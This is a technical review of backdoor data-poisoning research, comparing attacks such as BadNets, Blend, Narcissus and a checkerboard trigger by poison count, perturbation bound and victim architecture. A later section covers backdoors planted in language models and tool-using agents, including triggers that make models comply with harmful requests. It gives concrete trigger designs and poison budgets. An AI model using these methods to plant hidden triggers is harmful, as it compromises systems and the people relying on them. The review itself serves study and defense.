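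The factor of 19 is only an illustration. The errors are invented, *x* · *d* may differ between images, and the truck's error shrinks as the model learns to fit it. A deep network's features also change during training. Still, the formula shows that increasing either the error or the trigger's size strengthens the push. Dirty-label attacks increase the error by changing the label, and the label-consistent attack increases it by making the bird harder to recognize.

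Measurements on a real network support the idea that mislabeled poisons produce larger gradients. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tracked gradients while training a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Blend poisons. The poisons had much larger gradients than clean images at every poison rate and trigger strength tested, especially early in training. Their gradients were also more similar in direction, probably because they all pushed the model toward the same class. But at a poison rate of 0.1%, there were too few poisons to dominate the updates. The paper compared the poisons with ordinary clean images, not with triggered images that keep their correct labels, so it tests the illustration only in part.

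A large gradient does not always mean fast learning either. In the same benchmark, the loss on BadNets poisons fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although the trained model had learned the backdoor well. The suggested reason is that random changes to the training images often disrupt the small BadNets patch.

### The same number of poisons for every attack

Zeng and colleagues ran BadNets and Blend with wrong labels and with correct ones, and compared both with Narcissus, whose trigger they optimized on a surrogate. Every attack had the same number of poisons, and each figure is an average of three runs:

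| Dataset | Poisons | BadNets, wrong labels | BadNets, correct labels | Blend, wrong labels | Blend, correct labels | Narcissus, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 88.12% | 2.60% | 77.99% | 1.40% | 97.36% |
| PubFig | 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 1.55% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.39% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 85.81% |

On CIFAR-10, BadNets and Blend almost always worked when the poisoned images had wrong labels but hardly ever did when the labels were correct, a difference in success rate of 86 points for BadNets and 77 for Blend. With correct labels, both attacks had to poison about 70% of the target class, or 3,500 images, to pass 90% success. That is 140 times the 25 poisons in the table, far more than the factor of 19 in the illustration. At that level of poisoning, accuracy on clean images of the target class had fallen from 94% to about 85%.

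Narcissus did about 9 points better than dirty-label BadNets on CIFAR-10, a modest advantage given that its trigger may also fool some clean models. Its advantage was clearer on the other two datasets. With three poisoned faces, Blend with wrong labels was the only fixed trigger to have any real success, and it reached less than a third of Narcissus's rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, neither dirty-label attack reached 0.5%, about the rate misclassification would produce without a working backdoor, so wrong labels evidently do not guarantee success when poisons are scarce.

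Wrong labels also help when more images are poisoned. In another CIFAR-10 test, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 400 images, or 0.8% of the training set, using triggers without fine detail, which are harder for a frequency-based detector to spot. An earlier trigger of this kind succeeded 90.13% of the time with wrong labels and 12.71% with correct ones. A smoothed version of the Narcissus trigger succeeded 90.30% of the time with correct labels, about the same as the earlier trigger with wrong labels.

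### Trigger strength, amplification and scarce poisons

An equal number of poisons does not make the attacks equal in other respects. Their largest pixel changes were quite different:

| Attack | Largest change in training | Largest change at test time |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 255/255 | 255/255 |
| Blend | 51/255 | 51/255 |
| Narcissus | 16/255 | 48/255 |

By this measure, Narcissus has the weakest trigger, as Zeng and colleagues point out. But the measure ignores how many pixels change. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels alters only 27 values, so its ‖*d*‖² is at most 27. A Narcissus trigger alters the whole image, and its ‖*d*‖² can reach about 12 in training and 109 when amplified at test time, which is about four times the patch's maximum. A person would probably still notice the patch first.

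Only Narcissus used amplification, although Chen and colleagues had designed Blend to use it too. Blend might have done considerably better with a stronger overlay at test time, given the jump from 54% to 97% in the face-recognition experiment. Narcissus does worse without amplification. Lederer and colleagues measured rates of 59.06% on ResNet-18, 77.56% on VGG11 and 85.00% on MobileNetV2. Even with 500 poisons, all three are below the 88.12% that dirty-label BadNets reached with 25, though the two teams trained their victims differently.

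The poison rates are also far below the 5% to 20% that Zeng and colleagues give as the usual range for testing BadNets and Blend. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses rates of 5%, 10% and 20% with a 3-by-3-pixel white square. On CIFAR-10, even 5% would mean 2,500 poisons, a hundred times as many as in the Narcissus test. The zeros for BadNets on PubFig and near-zeros on Tiny-ImageNet therefore do not mean that the attack fails on those datasets in general.

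Wrong labels can also help an optimized trigger. On CIFAR-10, universal adversarial perturbations worked somewhat better with wrong labels than in the clean-label version without gradient matching. The gap is much smaller than for BadNets or Blend, perhaps because the victim already tends to respond to such a pattern. However, the results come from different teams, and Lederer and colleagues still concluded that dirty-label attacks outperform the best clean-label ones.

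### When a hidden trigger matches BadNets

In one published comparison, a clean-label attack did almost exactly as well as BadNets. Saha and colleagues tested their Hidden Trigger attack against it on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. The table gives the victim's accuracy on triggered source images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Poisons | BadNets | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
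| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The differences are small next to the variation between class pairs, which was 13 to 17 points.

The experiment's design explains much of this result. The attacker made the poisons using the victim's own frozen layers, so a Hidden Trigger poison gives the last layer almost the same features, with the same label, as a BadNets poison. In effect, matching the features lets the attacker insert a mislabeled example whose label looks correct.

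This equivalence does not hold when the victim trains from scratch. The Hidden Trigger attack almost always failed in that setting. BadNets does not need the victim's features to match the surrogate's, because the patch and the wrong label remain in the data whatever features the victim learns. It reached an 88.12% success rate with 25 poisons in the test by Zeng and colleagues, who also trained from scratch.

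### Fixed triggers on different architectures

At ordinary poison rates, several image networks learn fixed dirty-label triggers about equally well. In *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), BadNets, Blend and several other attacks exceeded 98% success on both ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) reports success rates on VGG-16 of 100% for BadNets and 96.9% for Blend with ImageNet images, and 100% and 99.2% with celebrity faces. Results this close to the maximum can hide differences, as they did for Narcissus.

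Differences between networks are clearer in harder settings. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored models for *SoK* to compare triggers on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Most used BadNets patches, with widths of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image and poison rates of 0.5% to 2%. VGG-19 was usually the easiest to attack, especially with few poisons, and AlexNet the hardest. Patch size could matter as much as the network. In one CIFAR-10 setting with a 1% poison rate, widening the patch from 6% to 8% raised attack success on ResNet-152 from 40% to over 90%.

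Abad and colleagues suggest that networks with more capacity can more easily store an extra pattern, and that AlexNet's dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training, may also affect the result. They are not certain of either explanation. Differences in training could also matter. All four networks started from pretrained weights, nearly all of which the team froze at first. The team still trained the normalization layers and final layer of the three newer networks, but only the final layer of AlexNet, where the attack success rate was nearly 0%. That rate rose once they retrained all of AlexNet's fully connected layers.

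BadNets can still work on a frozen AlexNet, though. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, only the last layer was trainable, and 100 poisons made the victim misclassify 57.6% of triggered source images. Their patch was about 13% of the image's width and their poison rate was nearly 6%, both well above the largest values that Abad and colleagues tried. The victim also only had to separate two classes.

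Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found a similar dependence on the victim, even though their triggers were fixed and made without using any network. They tested four kinds of trigger by fine-tuning ResNet-50 and two versions of NasNet, an architecture found by automated search, on data in which poisons replaced 10% of the target class. On flower photographs, the smaller NasNet was by far the hardest to attack, but on CIFAR-10 the three networks differed only slightly. Square patches worked best on the flowers, while a square and a faint wave pattern worked best on CIFAR-10.

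Chen and colleagues give the clearest example of two victims responding differently to the same triggers. They trained one face-recognition network, DeepID, from scratch. For the other, VGG-Face, they kept the pretrained layers and retrained only the last one:

| Pattern | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon cat | 95.70% with 230 poisons | 92.70% with 1,154 poisons |
| Random noise | 97.43% with 115 poisons | 99.86% with 11 poisons |

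The cartoon needed five times as many poisons on VGG-Face as on the other network for a slightly lower success rate, while the random pattern needed about a tenth as many for a higher one. Neither network was more vulnerable to both triggers. Chen and colleagues changed the training method along with the architecture, so they cannot tell which caused the reversal. Random noise may happen to produce distinctive features in VGG-Face's pretrained layers.

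There is less evidence on transformers. *BadRes* (2022) compared BadNets and Blend on three vision transformers. On one of them, BEiT, Blend reached 90.75% and BadNets was less effective, possibly because Blend's overlay covers the whole image, while BadNets' patch covers only part of it. Both attacks lost some of their effect on another, DeiT, which learns partly by imitating a second network.

These results suggest that when a surrogate-based attack succeeds less often on a new architecture than on the original one, part of the drop could reflect how easily the new network learns a trigger. Running a dirty-label attack with the same trigger on both architectures would help separate this effect from surrogate mismatch. Most transfer studies do not include such a control, although Sleeper Agent's gray-box results partly provide one.

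Wrong labels also seem to make an optimized trigger less sensitive to mismatch between surrogate and victim. Huang and colleagues generated triggers with one of four convolutional networks and trained each of the four as a victim, using wrong labels and a 1% poison rate. Triggers from ResNet-18 had a high success rate on every victim. Their triggers can also fool clean models, so the success rates only partly reflect how well victims learn a backdoor.

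### Does a larger model need more poisons?

The image experiments leave open whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. The most extensive test of this question used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

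Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated each setting with three random seeds. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

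The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop with little change in the result. The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. Packing many poisons into the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisons. More training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

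This setting differs from the image attacks in several ways:

- **The content of the poisons.** The attacker writes the whole document and puts the desired output right after the trigger. There is no class label to keep correct and no perturbation bound, so the poisons are closer to dirty-label examples than to clean-label ones.
- **The range of models.** All the models in the main experiment are transformers of the same general design. The study varies size and data, not architecture, and involves no surrogate.
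- **The measure of success.** For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. There is no direct equivalent in a classifier's attack success rate.

The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many images an attacker would need. Even for fixed image triggers, the number needed depends on the task, since 25 dirty-label patches were enough on CIFAR-10 but 50 were far too few on Tiny-ImageNet.

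In later work on language models, the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor varied widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) fine-tuned models with 1 and 8 billion parameters so that a trigger made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The threshold was about 50 poisons, whether the training set had 1,000 or 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studied hidden triggers in AI agents that use software tools. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. In both studies, the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data, but the thresholds differ by a factor of 15 or more.

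The count may not be quite constant across model sizes either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) trained language models of several sizes on text that included gibberish or unexpected switches into French, and found that their sensitivity to the poisons depended on model size and how far training had progressed.

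## A fixed pattern that needs no surrogate

When every label is correct and poisons are scarce, ordinary patches and overlays almost never work as triggers, but a fixed pattern can work without a surrogate. In 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced the Checkerboard trigger, which makes pixels alternately slightly lighter and slightly darker. They derived the pattern from an assumption about natural images, without training a model or examining any data. In their tests, it outperformed every surrogate-based attack limited to the same perturbation bound.

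### The earlier sinusoidal trigger

Fixed patterns for correctly labeled poisons date back to at least 2019. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, chose theirs by hand, looking for a signal too faint for people to notice but easy for a network to detect. MNIST digits have a nearly uniform dark background, so they added a ramp that brightens gradually from one side of the image to the other. A ramp was hard to detect against the texture of traffic-sign photographs, so there they used a wave:

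$$v(i,j)=\Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right).$$

Here *j* is the pixel's column, *m* is the number of columns, *f* is the number of waves across the image and Δ is the strength. With *f* = 6 and Δ = 20, an image 32 pixels wide gets faint vertical stripes about five pixels apart, which shift each value by at most 20 levels. Later papers call this attack SIG.

SIG requires no knowledge of the victim model, but it needed many poisoned images. On MNIST, Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% to 40% of the target class and found that the attack's success rate fell rapidly when they poisoned less than 20%. Success also varied by target class. With 30% of the class poisoned, the ramp caused other digits to be classified as a 2 in 71% of cases but as a 7 in only 49%. Raising the ramp's strength from 30 in training to 80 at test time increased these rates to 92% and 87%. On traffic signs, the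 published averages cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the average over all classes would be lower. Barni and colleagues left the search for the best signal to future work.

### How far a pattern stands out

Yang and colleagues treat that search as a statistical problem. A faint pattern stands out most if natural images rarely vary in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overall brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the strength of some fine texture has a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding 0.04 (about 10/255) to the brightness moves an image by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from natural variation. The same change in the fine texture moves it by four standard deviations.

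To extend this to whole images, let Σ be the covariance matrix of clean images, which records how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. The trigger adds αδ to every image, where δ is a pattern with values between −1 and 1 and α is its strength. For any set of pixel weights *w*, the Fisher discriminant ratio takes the squared gap between the average weighted sums of clean and triggered images, and divides it by the combined variance of the two groups. A fixed pattern moves all images equally, so both groups have the same variance. With the best possible weights, the ratio is

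$$\max_{w}\frac{(w\cdot\alpha\delta)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The best trigger of a given strength is therefore the pattern that maximizes δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The inverse matrix gives the most weight to directions in which natural images vary least.

Yang and colleagues then restrict the pattern to brightness, so that it changes red, green and blue by the same amount at each pixel. Without this restriction, the formula may favor unusual color combinations. They argue that many kinds of network can use brightness contrast as a cue.

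### From smooth images to alternating pixels

An attacker without data cannot estimate Σ. Yang and colleagues replace it with an assumption that holds for most photographs, namely that neighboring pixels have similar values. For a brightness pattern *g*, the quantity to maximize becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2.$$

The first sum covers every pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A pattern scores highly if its values change sharply between neighboring pixels, because such changes are rare in smooth images.

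An image of 2 by 2 pixels has four such pairs. Consider three patterns on it, a checkerboard, stripes and a constant:

$$\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}+1&+1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}+1&+1\\+1&+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the checkerboard, all four pairs have opposite signs. Each difference is 2 and its square is 4, so the first sum is 16. In the stripes, only the two vertical pairs differ, which gives 8. The constant pattern gives 0. The second sum is 4 for all three, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

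The proof for a full image uses the same counting. Each squared difference is at most 4, and each squared value is at most 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, so no pattern can score higher. Any other pattern with the same score must also have opposite extreme values in every neighboring pair, so the sign of one pixel determines its neighbors and, through them, the whole image. The only other pattern with the maximum score is therefore the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped.

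### What the proof covers

The result holds for any positive λ and β, even if some neighboring pairs count more than others, but it depends on which pixels count as neighbors. Diagonally opposite pixels are equal in the 2-by-2 checkerboard but differ in the stripes. If diagonal pairs also count, with weight η, the stripes score 8 + 8η against 16 for the checkerboard and overtake it once η exceeds 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, the threshold drops to about 0.52. Yang and colleagues chose the four-neighbor version because it is the simplest one that treats the two directions alike and leaves no weight to set.

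The derivation also ignores clipping, which occurs when the trigger would push a pixel outside the valid range. With clipping, the exact best pattern depends on the images. Yang and colleagues prove that the checkerboard remains best under a simplified model in which clipping affects every pixel in the same way.

Most importantly, the proof concerns the statistical separation between clean and triggered images. It does not involve a neural network, a training run or a small number of poisons, so a pattern could clearly separate the two sets of images and still have no effect on the victim. Yang and colleagues treat whether the victim learns the pattern as a separate, empirical question.

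### Eight patterns under the same conditions

To address that question, they trained ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons at 10/255 and varied only the pattern. Two of the patterns came from numerical searches that used the actual covariance of all 50,000 training images, one with the brightness restriction and one without. In the table, the middle column gives the sum of squared neighbor differences on a 32-by-32 image, for the patterns where it is easy to work out:

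| Pattern | Neighbor differences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 7,936 | 95.72% |
| Estimated from data, brightness only | – | 93.48% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |
| Estimated from data, any color | – | 10.23% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 3,968 | 4.15% |
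| Random color noise | – | 0.64% |

The brightness pattern later estimated from real images looked like a checkerboard with irregular patches, so the smoothness assumption seems to be a good substitute for the data.

The rest of the ranking fits the theory less well. Vertical and horizontal stripes have the same score, but their success rates differ by about 26 points. Random light and dark pixels also average that score but hardly worked. Both regularity and contrast between neighboring pixels evidently matter. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which may make a repeating pattern easier to learn, but the experiment doesn't test this.

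The brightness restriction also made a very large difference. Without it, the pattern derived from the covariance of the real images succeeded only 10.23% of the time. The numerical search is not guaranteed to find the best pattern, so a better colored one may exist. Still, the separation formula alone did not produce an effective trigger. The argument for restricting the pattern to brightness is much less rigorous than the proof that follows from it.

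### Blurring and compression

Such a fine pattern is easy to damage. Yang and colleagues found that a moderate blur reduced the attack's success rate to 0.67% on CIFAR-10 and 12.53% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 and 2.3 points respectively. A weaker blur had almost no effect. JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced the success rate to below 1% on both datasets, but at quality 95 the trigger still worked about half the time. Many photographs are shared as JPEG files, so ordinary compression might destroy some poisons before anyone trains on them.

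These measures protect only partially, because a modified version of the attack withstood them better. Subtracting the estimated checkerboard component from each image requires knowing the pattern, yet it was less effective than blurring and left attack success rates of 50% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on the ImageNet subset.

### Surrogate-based attacks on the same budgets

For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues gave every attack the same number of poisons. All but one also had the same perturbation bound in training, 16/255 on ImageNet and 10/255 elsewhere. Attacks that needed a surrogate used a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the victim, which should have helped them. The table shows success rates with no amplification, averaged over five runs:

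| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 poisons | CIFAR-100, 50 poisons | CelebA-8, 20 poisons | ImageNet-100, 520 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.36% | 0.35% | 7.17% | 0.11% |
| Label-consistent | 0.57% | 0.15% | 6.11% | 0.13% |
| Narcissus | 0.53% | 11.42% | 8.29% | 10.25% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10.18% | 8.04% | 47.82% | 1.37% |
| COMBAT | 6.08% | 4.77% | 36.45% | 57.68% |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 96.39% | 100.00% | 83.76% |
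| Attribute edits (no pixel bound) | 34.99% | 83.30% | 37.01% | 93.40% |

The clean-model rate for the checkerboard was at most 5.20%, so its success comes almost entirely from the poisons.

The last row shows the attack by Zhu and colleagues, which uses a generative model to edit visible attributes of an image. It was the only attack to beat the checkerboard on any dataset, but its poisons differ much more from the original images.

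Among the bounded attacks, COMBAT came closest to the checkerboard. On ImageNet, amplifying the trigger by 50% raised COMBAT's success rate to 85.43% and the checkerboard's to 98.14%, which halved the gap between them. On CIFAR-10, COMBAT's success rate was only 23.17% with the same amplification.

The perfect score on CelebA-8 may be due to the smooth backgrounds in portraits, which make a fine pattern more distinctive. ImageNet photographs contain more texture, and the attack needed far more poisons there. Its success rate fell to 59.23% with 460 poisons instead of 520. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image achieved a 74.41% success rate. The choice of target class made little difference on ImageNet, where the rate ranged from 79% to 88% across ten classes.

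Generating the poisons took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset. COMBAT, the label-consistent attack, and the attack of Yu and colleagues each took at least 100,000 seconds (over a day) on ImageNet.

The checkerboard's advantage is much smaller when poisons are plentiful. Yang and colleagues also compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, using what they describe as each attack's published settings. The checkerboard reached 100% with a bound of 16/255. Attribute edits reached 95.12%, the attack of Yu and colleagues 93.1%, SIG 92.5% and COMBAT 92.18%. SIG's wave pattern, chosen by hand in 2019, thus did as well as COMBAT's trained generator. However, Nguyen and colleagues had measured only 60.54% for a similar striped trigger on ResNet-18 with 500 randomly chosen images, so SIG's result seems to depend on details of the setup.

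A second team also reran Narcissus and COMBAT under tight limits. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* used bounds of 8/255 for Narcissus and about 10/255 for COMBAT, on datasets with 100 images per class. Each attack poisoned 20% of the target class, or 20 images:

| Small dataset | Narcissus | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.93% | 10.77% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 14.89% | 40.89% |
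| CelebA | 73.20% | 44.77% |

Yang and colleagues also found that both attacks do poorly on CIFAR-10 with about 20 poisons and a tight bound. On faces, Narcissus did far better here than the 8.29% in the larger test, with the same number of poisons. It probably helped that the poisons made up a fifth of the class instead of 0.04%. A model trained on so few faces also makes many mistakes that the attack didn't cause, and some of those may count as successes.

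### Why Narcissus scored so low

The 0.53% for Narcissus is very far from the original 97.36%. The two tests differed in the number of poisons, the training bound, amplification and the target class (airplane instead of bird). Other tests of Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 victims help to separate these differences:

| Test | Poisons | Bound in training | Trigger at test time | Attack success rate |
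|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 48/255 | 97.36% |
| Yu and colleagues, original settings | 500 | 16/255 | Amplified | 92% |
| Lederer and colleagues | 500 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 59.06% |
| Yu and colleagues, common limit | 500 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 50% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 47.86% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 0.97% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 0.53% |

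Removing amplification lowered the attack's success rate from 92% to 50% in the two tests by Yu and colleagues, which used the same victim architecture and number of poisons. Lederer and colleagues also got a moderate result without amplification, but they counted only images from one source class at a time, so their figure is a little harder to compare with the rest.

The number of poisons explains much less. Without amplification, 25 poisons did almost as well as 500, so going from 25 to 20 should hardly matter. The target class alone doesn't explain the failure either, since Yu and colleagues also used airplanes and reached 92%, though with many more poisons.

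The remaining explanation is the tighter bound, but the evidence for it conflicts. COMBAT also did much worse in the test by Yang and colleagues than in an earlier test by its own developers, who reached 72.31% success with 25 poisons at 16/255. Both drops would make sense if 10/255 is too tight a bound for so few poisons. But Zeng and colleagues got about 31% from Narcissus with 25 poisons at 2/255. Even if they tripled that trigger at test time, it would have reached 6/255, weaker than the trigger that succeeded 0.53% of the time.

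None of the listed settings therefore explains the near-zero result by itself. They may have a larger effect in combination, or the way Yang and colleagues rebuilt the trigger may have contributed. An overconfident surrogate made the original Narcissus loss almost useless for Arazzi and Nocera, and the same may have happened here. If so, the 0.53% partly reflects a failed optimization rather than the method's limit at this budget.

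The 50.1% that Yang and colleagues report for Narcissus with 500 poisons is easier to explain. It almost exactly matches the 50% that Yu and colleagues measured with every trigger limited to 16/255 in both training and testing. Four other attacks match as well:

| Attack | Yu and colleagues, limited to 16/255 | Yang and colleagues, "published settings" | Yu and colleagues, original settings |
|---|---|---|---|
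| Label-consistent | 23% | 23.12% | 96% |
| Invisible Poison | 73% | 73.1% | 98% |
| Narcissus | 50% | 50.1% | 92% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% | 61.3% | 71% |
| Yu and colleagues | 93% | 93.1% | 93% |

Invisible Poison, an attack from 2021, converts an ordinary trigger into faint noise. Some of the later figures may come from the earlier table, since separate experiments would rarely agree this closely, especially when Yu and colleagues appear to include target-class images in their success rates and Yang and colleagues exclude them. The 50.1% very probably describes Narcissus without amplification, and the figure for its original settings is closer to 92%. The label-consistent attack also looks far weaker in the later comparison than it was with its original visible patch.

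A simpler explanation for COMBAT's low result on CIFAR-10 is that the attack is effective but needs more poisons than this comparison allowed. Its developers normally used 2,500 poisons at 10/255, and Yang and colleagues found that it reached 92.18% with 500.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Because a checkerboard trigger is made without a surrogate, a difference between two victims reflects how readily each network learns the same pattern from the same number of poisoned examples, not a mismatch with a surrogate. Yang and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, including two transformers: CCT, a compact design that begins with convolutional layers, and ViT-Small, a standard vision transformer.

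| Victim | Clean accuracy | 20 poisons | 20 poisons, trigger doubled at test time | 100 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.53% | 98.83% | 99.99% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 94.55% | 95.72% | 99.99% | – |
| VGG16 | 93.06% | 92.13% | 99.94% | – |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.67% | 89.09% | 98.76% | – |
| CCT | 88.35% | 50.23% | 89.26% | 76.06% |
| ViT-Small | 83.81% | 35.77% | 79.63% | 53.58% |

Attack success rates on the four convolutional networks were within 10 points of one another, while the transformers were much harder to attack. But the transformers had learned something about the trigger, since doubling it at test time raised the success rate to 80% or more.

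The models rank in the same order by attack success as by clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data when they start from random weights, and that 50,000 small images are too few for them to learn either the task or the trigger well. The table includes only two transformers, both less accurate than all the convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how much of their lower attack success is due to architecture and how much to poor learning.

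The fine-tuning experiment supports their explanation. Yang and colleagues took three networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, including the classes used in the test, replaced the final layer and retrained all the weights on the 100-class subset, with 520 poisons at 16/255:

| Pretrained victim | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | With trigger amplified by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 82.13% | 96.93% |
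| ConvNeXt-S | 83.19% | 84.51% | 97.68% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 80.98% | 79.21% | 91.56% |

Swin-T was about as accurate as ResNet-50, and the attack worked nearly as well on it. A transformer that has learned the task properly is apparently not much harder to attack this way.

The checkerboard's success rate was 60 points lower on ViT-Small than on ResNet-18 even though it uses no surrogate, so when a surrogate-based attack does worse on a transformer, the surrogate may not be the only reason. A similar drop may partly explain Sleeper Agent's low success on the vision transformer tested by He and colleagues, although their transformer was pretrained.

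Transformers are not always the hardest models to backdoor, either. On two of three datasets, the latent-space trigger in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* worked better on a small vision transformer than on two convolutional networks, and COMBAT also did well on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Both tests poisoned a much larger share of the target class than the 0.4% in the checkerboard experiment. Yang and colleagues ran the surrogate-based attacks only on ResNet-18, so nobody has yet compared an optimized trigger with the checkerboard on the same transformer with the same number of poisoned samples.

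## Why optimized triggers carry over to new architectures

Many triggers optimized on a surrogate keep most of their effect when the victim has a different architecture. The surrogate may have little to do with this, because a checkerboard designed without one can also plant a backdoor in many different networks. There are four main explanations, and more than one could be true of the same attack. The trigger may point toward the interior of the target class, wherever a particular network's decision boundary lies. Networks trained on similar data may rely on the same faint cues. The victim may learn the trigger from the poisoned examples, regardless of what the surrogate responded to. Finally, some surrogates may be better than others at finding what characterizes a class.

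### The interior of the target class

Zeng and colleagues proposed the first explanation of why Narcissus triggers transfer. The trigger shifts images in a direction that makes a surrogate more confident about birds it already classifies correctly. They argue that this direction depends mainly on where the bird images lie, which is the same for every network, and less on each network's own decision boundaries.

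*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) shifted handwritten digits along a direction computed from the data alone, the difference between the average images of two classes. This direction should affect any classifier whose weights line up with it. The paper also constructed a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so a direction in the data transfers only if both models use it.

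Zeng and colleagues also point to how hard their trigger is to remove. They tested I-BAU, a defense that alternates between synthesizing a trigger and training the model to ignore it. I-BAU began to synthesize patterns that looked like natural features of the classes before it had fully removed the Narcissus trigger, so they concluded that the trigger is as persistent as those features. But a pattern unrelated to the target class can be persistent too. Yang and colleagues used a different defense, FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model on clean images, and their checkerboard trigger still succeeded 94.81% of the time on CIFAR-10.

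### Features that networks share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced transfer to cues in the data that predict the label but are easy to disturb. Let *y* be +1 for a bird and −1 for anything else, and let a feature *f* assign a number to each image, with an average of zero. The feature is useful but fragile if

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0,$$

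where δ ranges over the small changes allowed to the image. On average the feature agrees with the label, but the worst small change reverses the agreement. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network should affect the other.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each training image so that a standard classifier assigned it to a new class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, every image looked mislabeled. A network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 10% expected by chance. Accuracy was 43.7% when each old class always received the same new label, even though a network relying on the visible content would then have predicted the wrong class.

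Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images perturbed using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned best from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Ilyas and colleagues take this as evidence that the architectures share features. Their dataset also resembles a dirty-label attack in which every image is a poison, and the result shows that one network can learn from another's perturbations. Because susceptibility before poisoning and ease of learning go together in this experiment, it cannot show which of them explains why triggers transfer.

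Later studies limit how much ordinary networks can be said to share:

- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that fragile features are useful within one training method but not across methods. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between, for example, supervised learning and contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize different views of the same image.
- *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which regions of an image are sensitive to adversarial changes in different classifiers. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but positive between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed.
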